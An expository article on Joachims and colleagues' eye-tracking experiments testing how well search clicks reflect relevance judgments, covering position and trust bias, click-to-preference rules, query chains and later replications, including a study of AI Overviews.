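# Thorsten Joachims's eye-tracking studies of how clicks reflect human judgments

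## Why clicks needed checking, and how the two experiments were run

Thorsten Joachims is a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies how search engines can learn from their users. Between 2004 and 2007, he and several colleagues published the results of two laboratory experiments in which students searched the web with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Other people then judged the same search results, and the researchers compared those judgments with the students' clicks. A click was poor evidence that a result was good in itself, but fairly good evidence that it was better than a result the searcher had passed over.

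### Learning an order from examples

A search engine answers a query by computing a score for each candidate page and listing the pages from highest score to lowest. A simple ranker computes the score from features, which are numbers that describe the match between a query q and a page d. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) gives examples that include the number of words the query shares with the page, the number it shares with the page's title, and the page's PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to it. The ranker multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products, so the score is w · φ(q, d), where w is the list of weights and φ(q, d) is the list of features. Changing the weights can change the order of the pages.

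Engineers can set the weights by hand, but the work is slow and no single setting suits everybody. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* that both users and document collections differ. Machine learning can fit the weights to each case automatically if it has examples of good orderings, which put the most relevant results first. Relevance means how well a result serves the question behind the search. It is a matter of human judgment, and examples of such judgment were scarce.

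Explicit feedback is a judgment that a person is asked to give, such as a rating or a ranking. Experts charge for it, and in Joachims's experience ordinary users rarely volunteer it. With implicit feedback, researchers use people's behaviour, such as clicks, to infer what they want. A large search engine receives millions of queries a day and can log every click at almost no cost, with no extra effort from its users.

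People click on results that look relevant, but they can only click on results they have seen, and the search engine's ranking determines what they see first. A page in ten-thousandth place will get practically no clicks even if it is the best page on the web for that query. Joachims had a less extreme case from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. LASER ran three ranking methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality. Yet the average position of the clicked results, over about 1,400 queries, was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04 for the three methods, so they would have seemed equal if quality were measured by click position. Joachims attributed this to people looking through the first ten or so results and clicking on the most promising ones, however good or bad the whole selection is.

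He proposed reading a click as a pairwise preference, a judgment that one item is better than another. He concluded that it is not an absolute judgment about a single item, such as "this result is relevant". If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, it is hard to tell whether the third is any good, but the person plausibly thought it was better than the second.

Joachims had already built a working ranker on this idea. His program, Striver, pooled the results of five search engines, and about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches in the autumn of 2001. He extracted preferences from 260 of their queries and used them to train a set of weights. He then mixed the learned ranking with Google's into a single list, in a way that hid from users which engine had supplied each link. They clicked on more links from the learned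 ranking on 29 queries and more from Google's on 13, with no difference on the other 46.

That was good evidence that the preferences were useful in bulk, but it did not show how often individual preferences were correct. The method also assumed that people read down the list from the top and so must have seen the results they skipped. A click log cannot confirm this because it does not record what people looked at. Earlier research had not settled the matter either. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reviewed this work and noted that reading time had indicated interest in news stories. In search, however, Kelly and Belkin had found that it did not indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and tasks. Most of these studies had also tested absolute judgments rather than preferences between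 results.

Eye tracking could supply the missing record of where people looked. The first results appeared in 2004 in a two-page report by Granka, Joachims and Gay, *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*. It covered 397 queries and included only what people did up to their first click, which came after 7.78 seconds on average. The team was still gathering relevance judgments, so the report could describe where people looked but not how relevant their chosen results were.

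### Two groups of students

For the first experiment, Phase I, the researchers recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates aged 18 to 23, mostly from the social sciences and engineering, and offered them extra class credit. They obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29. (The 2004 report gives 36 recruits and 26 complete records, but its count of 19 men and 15 women adds to 34.) Thirty-one of the students named Google as their main search engine.

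Every student got the same ten questions. Five were navigational and required finding a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses or the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. The other five were informational and asked for a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is or who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The experimenters read the questions out one at a time, and the students said each answer aloud when they found it. The students knew that the study was about web search, but not that it was about the results page.

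The students could type any query, reword it and follow any link, which kept the task close to ordinary searching. They averaged 1.9 queries per question, ranging from 1.3 for the bus map to 2.8 for the statistician, and made 0.9 clicks per query. Few students saw the same results page, because 70 percent of the queries in Phase I occurred only once. The fixed questions partly made up for this, since anyone who later judged the results knew exactly what the searcher was looking for.

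For Phase II, the researchers recruited 22 new students in the same way and got usable eye data from 16. They kept the same questions and instructions but randomly assigned each student to one of three conditions. Of the 16, six saw Google's results in their normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse.

In an ordinary ranking, the first result is usually more relevant than the second, so observation alone cannot show whether people tend to click on it because of its quality or its position. Swapping the top two results separates these explanations. Reversing the order of all the results on the page made the ranking much worse while keeping the same set of results, which showed how people choose when the results near the top are poor.

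A proxy, a server between the students' browser and Google, made the changes. It intercepted each results page, rearranged it and passed it on without noticeable delay, and the page still looked like a genuine Google page. None of the students said they had suspected anything when asked afterwards. In both phases, the proxy also logged clicks and removed advertisements so that pages looked alike and roughly the same number of results fitted on the screen. It stored a copy of every page that the students visited or that a results page linked to, for the judges to use later.

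### What the eye tracker could and could not show

The tracker was a commercial model, the ASL 504. Its camera films the eye, and software works out the direction of gaze from the centre of the pupil and the reflection of light on the cornea. Eyes rest on one spot on the page and then jump to the next. A rest of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds is called a fixation, and researchers take it as a sign that the person is reading. The jumps, called saccades, last only 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is too short to take in much.

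The researchers used the word "abstract" for each entry on a results page, which consists of a title, a short extract and the page's address. They drew a zone around each abstract and counted it as viewed if at least one fixation fell inside. This standard is lenient, since one fixation is only long enough to read a word or two, and the student may not have read all of a "viewed" abstract.

The eye tracker was also imprecise. In a later chapter, *Eyetracking in Online Search*, Granka, Feusner and Lorigo calculated that the usual accuracy of one degree of visual angle means an error of 32 to 53 pixels on a common 17-inch monitor, where a line of text is about 10 pixels high. A tracker can therefore show with fair confidence which abstract a person is looking at, but not which line or word. The Cornell data provide a rough check on this, because a person can hardly click on a link without looking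 at it. In Phase I, the tracker registered a look at the abstract before only 90.6 percent of clicks on the first result and 81.8 percent of clicks on the sixth. Joachims and colleagues attributed the gap to the tracker's limits and perhaps to peripheral vision, so some abstracts recorded as unseen were probably seen.

Even a perfect eye tracker would not record what a person thought. A student may reject an abstract, misread it or barely take it in, and the fixation looks the same in all three cases. To find out whether students clicked on the better results, the researchers needed independent judgments of which results were better.

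### The judges and their agreement

Five judges, none of them among the students, gave their opinions of the results. For Phase I, each judge took all the results pages from two of the ten questions. The judge saw the abstracts from one page in shuffled order, which hid Google's ranking, and typed a number beside each to show how promising it looked for finding the answer. Only the order of the numbers mattered, and judges could give two abstracts the same number if they looked equally promising. The researchers asked for an ordering rather than a mark of "relevant" or "irrelevant" because people make comparisons more reliably than absolute judgments in many tasks. They deliberately did not use trained assessors because they wanted to know how good the data would be if one simply asked ordinary users.

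In Phase II, the judges ordered together all the results that one student had met while working on a question, across every query the student had tried. They also ordered the web pages themselves, using copies the proxy had stored. Students decide whether to click based on the abstract, so the judgments of the abstracts are the fair test of whether a click was sensible. The judgments of the pages show whether a promising abstract led to a relevant page.

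To measure agreement between judges, Joachims and colleagues had each judge also order ten results pages from two questions assigned to other judges. When two judges both had a preference between two Phase I abstracts, they preferred the same one 89.5 percent of the time. In Phase II, agreement was 82.5 percent for abstracts and 86.4 percent for pages. The researchers guessed that the lower agreement on abstracts came from the larger sets and the less compact task. These figures exclude pairs that either judge considered tied.

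The agreement rate between human judges sets the standard for clicks. A coin toss would match a judge half the time, while a second person, asked directly, matches the judge 89.5 percent of the time. Joachims and colleagues treated 89.5 percent as an upper bound on the accuracy one could hope for even from explicit feedback, and preferences inferred from clicks cannot reasonably be expected to exceed it.

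A signal could in principle match a judge more often than the 89.5 percent of the time that two judges agree with each other. Suppose that each pair of results has a true order and that every judge gets it right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.895 when p is about 0.94, so a flawless signal would match a single judge about 94 percent of the time. But in practice the alternative to reading clicks is asking another fallible person, so 89.5 percent is the right figure to compare clicks against.

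### Publication, and the limits of the sample

The 2005 paper appeared at the annual conference of SIGIR, the main association for research on information retrieval. Joachims wrote it with Laura Granka, Bing Pan, Helene Hembrooke and Geri Gay, a group that combined computer science with communication and information science. Filip Radlinski, a computer scientist at Cornell, joined them for the longer 2007 article in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. That article described the recruiting and judging more fully, and its main addition was an analysis of query chains, the series of reworded searches that people make to answer one question. The National Science Foundation funded part of the work. By 2007, Granka worked at Google, which had also supported the work with a gift.

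*In Google we trust*, published the same year by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, describes an experiment from the same research programme and focuses on how far students relied on Google's order. The 2005 paper won SIGIR's 2016 Test of Time Award and was reprinted in the June 2017 issue of SIGIR Forum. SIGIR gives the award for long-lasting influence, choosing among full papers from its conference 10 to 12 years earlier.

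Joachims and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only one search engine and one group of people, who were young, well educated and used search engines several times a week. They warned that less practised users might behave quite differently, as might people searching a company's internal pages or their own computer. The way a search engine words and lays out its abstracts probably affects behaviour too. Each condition in Phase II also had only five or six students with usable eye data, so one unusual searcher could shift the results noticeably.

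In April 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated Pan and colleagues' version of the experiment with 25 students in Germany, using new questions and fixed results pages (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Where these students looked still depended more on a result's position than on its relevance, but what they clicked on depended more on relevance.

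## What people looked at, and what besides relevance moved their clicks

### Where the students looked

In Phase I, the students looked at the first and second abstracts almost equally often, but their first click fell on the first result far more often than on the second. They looked less and less at results from the third down. Only the first five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling, and attention dropped again below those. The remaining results got little attention, but it was spread fairly evenly, perhaps because the exact order mattered less to students who had scrolled. Granka and colleagues report that students went on to a second page of results in under 5 percent of cases. This uneven attention is enough to produce position bias, in which higher results get more clicks because more people look at them.

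On average, the students read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two abstracts within the first two or three fixations, took longer to reach the third, and reached the seventh to tenth much later. But individual scans were often less orderly. In an analysis that Granka and colleagues describe, only about a fifth of the scans went strictly down the list without going back. In roughly two thirds, the student looked at some abstract before having seen all those above it, usually skipping just one. A typical scan had 16 fixations but covered only about three different abstracts, so the students must have spent much of their time going back and forth between a few candidates.

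Students who clicked on a result had usually, but not always, looked at the ones above it. Before clicks on the third result, the tracker recorded a look at the second 82.6 percent of the time and at the first 73.9 percent. Before clicks on the fifth, it recorded a look at the first only 54.5 percent of the time. In general, students were more likely to have looked at results just above the one they clicked than at those further up.

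Students looked much less at the results below the one they clicked. Joachims and colleagues found that when students clicked one of the first four results, they had viewed the abstract immediately below it about half the time (47.6 to 56.8 percent). The figure fell to 18.2 percent for clicks on the fifth result, because the sixth abstract was often off the screen. So most students took the first result that looked promising enough instead of surveying the page for the best one.

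### How far relevance counted

If people clicked only by position, their clicks would contain no information about relevance. Phase II tested this with a reversed condition that put Google's lowest-ranked results at the top. The average position of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal condition and 4.03 in the reversed one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). In the reversed condition, the students also looked further down the page and clicked less often, making 0.64 clicks per query compared with 0.80 in the normal condition.

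If only position had mattered, the average clicked position would have stayed at 2.66 when the results were reversed. If the students had picked exactly the same results wherever they appeared, it would have moved to 8.34 on a page of ten, because reversing the list turns position 2.66 into position 11 − 2.66. The actual average, 4.03, is about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34. This comparison is rough because the students typed their own queries and saw different pages, but it suggests that they noticed the poor results near the top and only partly made up for them.

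### The contest between the first two results

The first result got far more clicks than the second, which could be because of its relevance or its position. To separate these explanations, Joachims and colleagues sorted the Phase II pages by which of the top two abstracts the judges preferred, then counted the clicks.

| Condition | Abstract the judges preferred | Clicked first only | Clicked second only | Clicked both | Clicked neither | Pages |
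|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Normal | Tied | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 29 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 28 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 36 |
| Swapped | Tied | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 | 50 |

The informative pages are those where the student clicked just one of the two abstracts. In the normal condition, students chose the better abstract on 19 of 20 such pages when it was first, but on only 2 of 7 when it was second. Someone who chose by relevance alone would pick the better abstract equally often in either position. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and found that a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003).

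The normal condition alone leaves another explanation open. The gap in quality between the two results may be wider when Google ranks the better one first than when it gets the order wrong, so the students might have missed the better abstract in second place only because the difference was hard to see. The swapped condition moved Google's first result to second place, so any wide gaps would now tend to favour second place. The better abstract still got the click 15 times in 16 when it was first and only 7 times in 17 when it was second (again p = 0.003).

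The tied pages also suggest that users favored the first result, although the researchers did not test those pages. When the judges saw no difference between the two abstracts, the first got 9 of the 10 single clicks in the normal condition and 11 of the 14 in the swapped condition, where Google had originally ranked the other result higher.

These counts come from a handful of students in each condition, and on more than half of the pages the student clicked on neither of the top two results. Fisher's test treats every page as independent evidence, but one student who habitually clicked the top link could have supplied several of the ten clicks on a worse first result in the swapped condition. Two different groups of students showed the same pattern, which helps make the direction of the effect believable, but its size is very uncertain.

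Joachims and colleagues used the term "trust bias" for the tendency of higher results to get more clicks than their relevance warrants, even when people have looked at the alternatives. They tested for it with the top two results because students looked at both about equally often. However, that comparison covers whole visits to a page, including looks that came after a click. In Phase I, the tracker had recorded a look at the second abstract before only 56.8 percent of clicks on the first. The researchers did not give separate counts for pages where the student had looked at both abstracts before choosing. Some of the first result's advantage in the table may therefore be position bias, from students who clicked before they had seen the second abstract.

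### Weak results that win clicks on a bad page

Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. To measure this, Joachims and colleagues averaged the relevance ranks that judges had given the clicked abstracts, with 1 for the most relevant. The average was 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed one (p = 0.02). When the results near the top were poor, the students clicked on less relevant ones. The researchers called this quality-of-context bias, and it means that a click on a badly ordered page is weaker evidence of relevance than a click on a well-ordered one.

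In 2005, Joachims and colleagues called it "quality bias" and measured it differently. They pooled the normal and swapped conditions and left out clicks below fifth place, to focus on cases where students in the reversed condition had seen less relevant abstracts. That gave averages of 2.67 and 3.27. The difference looks larger than the one in the 2007 article, but the two comparisons cover different sets of clicks, so they don't show that the effect shrank.

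It is less clear that this is a separate bias. A reversed page holds the same results, so position bias alone would send more clicks to the poor ones once they were at the top. A cleaner test would keep one result in the same place and replace its neighbours with better or worse ones. Either way, anyone reading a click log cannot treat a click as a fixed amount of approval.

### Was it trust in Google?

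Joachims and colleagues drew two different conclusions from the same table of clicks. In 2005, they concluded that users have "substantial trust" in the search engine's ability to estimate relevance, and that this trust influences their clicks. In 2007, they concluded only that a result's position substantially influences whether users click it. They offered trust as a conjecture and pointed out that order affects people's choices in other settings too.

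The 2007 wording fits the evidence better because swapping two results can show that position changes clicks, but not why. A student might click the top link out of habit, because Google is usually right, or because it is the first acceptable link and going back takes only a few seconds.

Pan and colleagues, including Joachims and three of his other co-authors, kept the stronger claim in an article published in April 2007, the same month as the longer Joachims article. They again concluded that students had substantial trust in Google's ranking, because they strongly favoured higher links even when the abstracts were less relevant. They also found that students given worse rankings examined the results more closely but were still less successful in their searches.

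This was probably not independent confirmation, because Pan and colleagues seem to have analysed the Phase II sessions. Their experiment had the same three conditions, ten search tasks and five outside judges. A later survey by members of the same team also supports this. *Eye tracking and online search* (Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues, 2008) counts three eye-tracking experiments by the team and lists the article by Pan and colleagues among the publications describing the first two. The third was new in the survey. If Phases I and II are the first two, no other experiment could have supplied Pan and colleagues' data.

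Guan and Cutrell (2007), working outside Cornell, provide better evidence that a bad order harms searchers. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, they moved the result people needed to different positions on the first page. When it was fairly low, people searched for longer and found it less often. This supports the finding that position matters but, like the Cornell experiments, does not show whether trust is the reason.

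The 2016 German replication found a weaker effect of position. Schultheiß and colleagues modeled how position and relevance each related to where their 25 students looked and what they clicked. They compared the two factors using F values, which are larger when a factor explains more of the variation relative to what is left unexplained. For looking, the F value was 7.5 for position and 3.6 for relevance, and for clicking it was 8.3 for position and 33.7 for relevance.

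In the normal order, the first result drew up to 80 percent of first clicks. It still drew about 55 percent when the researchers moved it to second place, and about half when they moved it to the bottom of the page. Position also mattered. No student clicked on any of the last five results in the normal order, but those results drew up to 10 percent of clicks each when the reversed order put them at the top.

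The experiment in the German article cannot establish that people had come to trust Google less, despite the title, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Most of the participants were studying library and information management or related subjects, and the researchers suspected that courses on web searching had affected the students' choices. The students also could not write their own queries.

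The relevance judgments also came from different people. At Cornell, five outsiders made them, whereas in Germany each student rated the abstracts on a slider from 0 to 100 after finishing the task. Schultheiß and colleagues considered this an advantage, and it does capture what the searcher found relevant. But a person's clicks should match their own opinions better than a stranger's, and students may have rated a result more highly because they had already chosen it. Both effects would make relevance look more important than it did at Cornell, even if people behaved the same way.

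In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023) asked people whether they trusted higher results more, which none of the studies above did. They ran three online experiments with 3,196 people. Each participant saw an imitation results page for a question about Covid-19, clicked the result they would use to answer it, and then rated one or more results for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly shuffled the accurate results for each person, so the higher ones were no better on average than the lower ones.

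The odds of a click on an accurate result still fell by about 16 percent with each step down the page, so the odds in tenth place were about a fifth of those in first. Trustworthiness ratings, however, did not vary with position, whether or not people had clicked on the result, although people rated the results they clicked on 0.69 points higher overall.

This doesn't necessarily refute trust bias, because "trust" has two meanings here. Williams-Ceci and colleagues pointed out that Pan and colleagues meant trust in Google's ranking, while the Williams-Ceci experiments measured trust in the information or its source. Someone can expect Google to put the most useful page first without thinking that page is more honest or accurate than the one below it. Participants also rated one result at a time, after a click, which may have encouraged more careful thought than a quick choice between links.

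The experiments rule out the simple explanation that people click on high results because they find them more credible. They fit at least as well with the idea that people save effort by taking an early result that seems good enough. There is good evidence that position draws clicks beyond what relevance explains, but it is still a conjecture that trust in Google is the cause, so "trust bias" is best treated as a name for the pattern.

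### When an AI answer sits at the top

The Cornell students saw a plain list of links. Google now often places an AI Overview, a short machine-written answer, above the links. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 36 people in Melbourne as each worked through ten search tasks on imitation Google pages with an Overview. On average, participants fixated on the Overview for a total of 27.3 seconds and on the links for 14.8 seconds, even though the links contained 2.8 times as many words.

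Below the Overview, people treated the links much as earlier searchers had. Viewing time, adjusted for the number of words, fell from the first link to the second, third and fourth, and clicks followed position closely. Total viewing time was about four times as long above the scroll line as below it. But the first link took only 9 percent of viewing time, compared with 31 percent in an earlier experiment that showed only links, although that experiment used different people and pages.

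Allawati and colleagues suspected that people read the Overviews because they were interesting, not just because they came first. Earlier research had found that advertisements at the top of a page got less attention than the first ordinary result. The experiment could not test this suspicion because the Overview was always at the top. People do not seem to have read the Overviews because they trusted them more. Of the 33 people who answered a question about trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 chose the Overviews, and the other six gave mixed answers or saw no difference.

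The participants used prepared queries, and the researchers had removed the reference links from the Overviews, which may have changed how people divided their time. Even so, the long viewing times suggest a problem with inferring preferences from clicks. A person who finds the answer in the Overview may never click on a link, and the click log will look the same as if they had read and rejected all the links.

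## How clicks were turned into preferences, and how often these were right

Joachims and colleagues relied on Joachims's earlier idea that someone who skips the second result and clicks on the third probably prefers the third. They did not correct clicks directly for the effects of position and neighbouring results because that would require knowing how much each searcher trusts the search engine and how good its results are, both of which they considered hard to measure.

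In 2005, the researchers supported this reading with marketing research that had found people tend to compare options in pairs. In 2007, they linked it to revealed preference, a theory from economics. Economists cannot observe how much a shopper values each product, but they can infer from a purchase that the shopper preferred it to the alternatives. In search, the click corresponds to the purchase, and relevance corresponds to the value that cannot be observed.

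A click can indicate a preference only over results the person considered, so the researchers compared a clicked result mainly with those above it, which people had usually looked at before clicking.

### The main rule

They called their main rule Click > Skip Above. Let l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on be the results in the order shown, let rel(l) be the relevance of a result to the searcher, and let C be the set of positions the searcher clicked. The rule then gives the preference

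rel(lᵢ) > rel(lⱼ) for every i in C and every j < i that is not in C.

In the researchers' example, a search returns seven results, l₁ to l₇, and the person clicks on the first, third and fifth. The click on l₁ gives no preference because no result is above it. The click on l₃ is taken to mean that l₃ is preferred to l₂, and the click on l₅ that l₅ is preferred to both l₂ and l₄. The rule doesn't order the three clicked results relative to each other, and it gives no information about l₆ and l₇, which the person may never have seen.

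This approach accounts for both biases the researchers found. It produces a preference only when someone skips a higher result and clicks a lower one, so clicks that just follow the search engine's order produce none. It also compares results on the same page, so a click on a page of poor results shows only that one result looked better than others there.

In Phase I, 80.8 percent of these preferences agreed with the judges, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss and 89.5 percent for a second judge. As with the agreement between judges, these figures count only pairs on which the judge had a strict preference. They therefore exclude pairs the judge rated as equal, even when the rule produced a preference. Such ties may have been common, since in the Phase II counts for the top two results, the judges saw no difference on 79 of 199 pages.

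The rule was still usually right when the researchers changed the order of Google's results. It was right 88.0 percent of the time in the normal condition, 79.6 percent with the top two results swapped and 83.0 percent with the results in reverse order. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the samples were small enough that a moderate drop could have been missed. Across all of Phase II, the rule's preferences matched the judges' 83.1 percent of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other (82.5 percent).

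The true uncertainty is larger than the published margins, such as ±3.6 points for Phase I, because the preferences are not independent. One click on the fifth result can produce four preferences, and if the click was a mistake, all four may be wrong. Joachims and colleagues acknowledged this problem and noted that most learning algorithms also assume independent examples.

### Four variations

The researchers tested four other rules on the same clicks. The table gives the percentage of preferences that matched the judges' opinions of the abstracts, except in the last column, which uses their opinions of the web pages.

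| Rule | Preferences per query | Phase I | Phase II normal | Phase II swapped | Phase II reversed | Phase II all | Phase II, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | 1.37 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 78.2 |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 1.18 | 83.1 | 89.7 | 77.9 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Click > Earlier Click | 0.20 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 46.9 | 64.3 |
| Click > Skip Previous | 0.37 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
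| Click > No-Click Next | 0.68 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 67.4 |
| A second judge | – | 89.5 | – | – | – | 82.5 | 86.4 |

Last Click > Skip Above uses only the final click on a page, on the theory that people know more by then. It did slightly better because it left out the preferences that came from earlier clicks, which were right only 67.1 percent of the time in Phase I and 77.5 percent in Phase II.

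Click > Earlier Click assumes that each later click was on a better result. If the person in the example clicked on l₃, then l₁, then l₅, it ranks l₅ first, l₁ second and l₃ third. The data did not support this rule, which was right 67.2 percent of the time in Phase I but only 28.6 percent in the reversed condition. Joachims and colleagues suspected that students who saw a bad results page read more of it before their first click, so even their early choices were well informed.

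The opposite of this rule, that earlier clicks mark better results, would have been right 71.4 percent of the time in the reversed condition but only 25 percent in the normal one. *IncVNM* (2026), which describes a product recommendation system, makes this opposite assumption. It may suit shoppers who open their favourite product first and then return for the next best. At Cornell, click order was not a reliable guide in either direction, although the rule produced so few preferences that its figures are very uncertain.

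Click > Skip Previous compares a clicked result only with the one directly above it, which the person is most likely to have seen. Overall, it was no more accurate than the main rule, so the skipped results further up were about as informative as the nearest one.

Click > No-Click Next treats a clicked result as better than the one directly below it, if the person did not click that one too. In the example, it ranks l₁ above l₂, l₃ above l₄ and l₅ above l₆. (The 2007 article misprints the last of these as l₅ above l₅.) It had the highest score in Phase I, 84.1 percent, but this is misleading because the rule always favours the higher of two results, and Google's order is usually right. The rule would score 62.4 percent even if people always clicked the first result without looking. The reversed condition is a harder test because the higher result is then usually the worse one. The rule scored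 70.0 percent there, which is better than chance but well below the 83.0 percent for Click > Skip Above.

For four of the five rules, agreement fell by about three points on average when the judges rated the web pages instead of the abstracts. This is a small loss, given that the students chose before they saw the pages. Agreement for the fifth rule, Click > Earlier Click, rose from 46.9 to 64.3 percent. People who click on a misleading abstract can come back and choose another result, so a later click may well lead to a better page even if its abstract was no better. None of these individual changes was statistically significant.

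### Why clicks against the order say more

In Phase II, clicks that went against the order of the top two results matched the judges' preferences more often than clicks that followed it. When students clicked only on the second result, the judges preferred it on 9 of 11 pages (82 percent). When they clicked only on the first, the judges preferred it on 34 of 49 pages (69 percent). These totals combine the normal and swapped conditions and leave out ties. Joachims and colleagues did not pool the counts themselves.

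The first result was better on 64 of the 120 pages without ties, or 53 percent. A lone click on it raised the chance that it was better from 53 to 69 percent, while a lone click on the second result raised that result's chance from 47 to 82 percent. Students were about five times as likely to click only on the second result when it was better (9 of 56 pages) as when it was worse (2 of 64). For lone clicks on the first result, the ratio was only about two.

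This makes sense if many people click the first result because of its position, since position gives them no such reason to click the second. But the second result's rate comes from only eleven clicks, nine of them correct. If two of those nine had been wrong, the rate would have fallen below the first result's.

### Preferences across several queries

Rules that work within a single results page can only compare results the searcher saw there. If the best page on the web is missing from the list, nobody can click on it. People often solve this problem by rewording the query. In Phase II, the students made 2.2 queries per question on average, and about 40 percent of their queries led to no click.

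Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, used these series of reworded searches to extract further preferences, and the 2007 article tested more versions of the idea. If someone searches for "oed", clicks on nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks on a result, that result is probably a good answer to "oed" too, even if the page never contains that term. A search engine could hardly learn this from clicks on a single results page.

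When the earlier query had no clicks, the researchers assumed the person had looked at its top two results and rejected them. They ranked the result the person clicked later above both. These preferences agreed with the judges 84.2 percent of the time for abstracts and 84.5 percent for web pages, and agreement was at least 80 percent in all three conditions.

Part of this success may come from people's skill at rewording queries. Joachims and colleagues found, without using clicks, that the top result of a later query was better than that of an earlier one in 69.4 percent of the pairs with a strict preference. This is a higher baseline than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, although it covers all pairs of queries in a chain, not just those with the right pattern of clicks.

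Preferences were less reliable when the earlier query had received a click. If someone clicked on results 1, 3 and 5, reworded the query and then clicked on a new result, the researchers ranked the new result above the skipped results 2 and 4 from the earlier query. This was right 84.5 percent of the time in the normal condition but only 54.6 percent in the reversed one, which could not be distinguished from chance with a sample of that size. They suggested that people were comparing the new result with ones they could no longer see, and that choices based on memory are less accurate.

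Radlinski and Joachims also tested whether the top-two rule's accuracy depended on the missing click or only on which results were compared. When they applied the rule to earlier queries that did have a click, leaving out the clicked results, its accuracy fell to 67.7 percent. Leaving a page without clicking anything is therefore much stronger evidence than skipping particular results.

In the experiments, the researchers knew which queries belonged together because each student was working on a known question. Outside the experiments, they had to infer this from the search logs. On the Cornell University Library's website, Radlinski and Joachims grouped queries that came from the same internet address within half an hour. When they checked the resulting pairs by hand, 91.6 percent belonged together. A trained classifier reached a precision of 96.5 percent, but they decided the gain was not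 worth the extra computation. Grouping may be harder in general web search, where people's interests can drift during a long session.

### Learning without reversing the list

A program can learn a bad ranking even from accurate preferences. Every preference from Click > Skip Above places a lower result above a higher one. If the program can use a result's existing rank as a feature, it can satisfy all of these preferences by giving high ranks negative weight, which reverses the whole list. Preferences from query chains don't prevent this, because the result clicked later was usually far down the earlier list or missing from it.

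The main rule produces a preference only when people disagree with the order of the results, so it produces none when they click on the first result and stop. Click > No-Click Next produced some preferences that agreed with the order, but too few to outweigh the rest.

Radlinski and Joachims solved the problem by building in the assumption that the existing order is usually right. They described a page's original rank with 28 features, one for being in first place, one for being in the top two and so on down to the top 100. The first result has all 28 features and the hundredth has only one. They required the weight on each feature to be at least a positive number, w. The first result therefore gets at least 28w points from its rank and the hundredth gets at least w, so the program cannot reverse the list by changing these weights.

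The learning method can still move a page by learning that the page suits a particular word, such as "oed". For a one-word query, a page from outside the top 100 must earn at least 28w more points from that word than the original first result does in order to outrank it. The method penalises large weights, so it makes such a change only if enough preferences support it.

They tested this on the library's search engine, which covered about 13,500 web pages. From 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks, they extracted 120,134 preferences, of which 45,610 did not depend on query chains. To compare two rankings, they mixed the results into a single list, as Joachims had done with Striver. The ranking trained with query chains beat the original on 392 queries, lost on 239 and tied on 579. It also beat a ranking trained without query chains, by 211 to 160, with 855 ties. Both differences were statistically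 significant, so the preferences were accurate enough to improve a working search engine.

A simulation suggests that the method can work when many preferences are wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) varied how well 4,000 simulated users could judge abstracts. The ranking improved even when 48 percent of preferences were wrong, although it improved less as errors increased. Making users more likely to click on high-ranked results did no lasting harm. However, the simulated users followed a simple model that the researchers had written, and the researchers thought some of the improvement at the highest error rate might be an artefact of that model.

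### Results outside the laboratory

The main rule, Click > Skip Above, did much worse on ordinary searches. In *Learning User Interaction Models for Predicting Web Search Result Preferences* (2006), Agichtein, Brill and colleagues tested it against trained judges' ratings for 3,500 queries from the logs of a major search engine, covering more than 120,000 searches. The rule was right 62.7 percent of the time, and adding Click > No-Click Next raised this to 63.8 percent.

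Agichtein and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to the inconsistency of individual users. Another likely reason is that the Cornell judges knew the exact question behind each search, whereas people who rate results for logged queries usually have to guess it. The rule is still useful, because every Click > Skip Above preference contradicts the search engine's order. At 62.7 percent accuracy, most of the pairs it picked out were ones that the search engine had in the wrong order.

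Combining many people's clicks worked better. Agichtein and colleagues calculated how often people usually click on each position and subtracted this from how often they clicked on a given result. A fifth result with more clicks than usual for its position could then rank above a first result with fewer than usual for its own. Their best method based on clicks alone was right 71.7 percent of the time and recovered about 8 percent of the judges' preferences, the same share as the simple rule.

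People also sometimes skip a relevant result because its abstract tells them enough, as Agichtein and colleagues pointed out. A student looking for the name of New York's tallest mountain might read it in the second abstract and then click on the third result to confirm it. Click > Skip Above would then rank the third result above the second, which supplied the answer. Query chains have the same weakness if someone learns a useful name from an abstract and puts it into the next query. AI Overviews probably make such cases more common.

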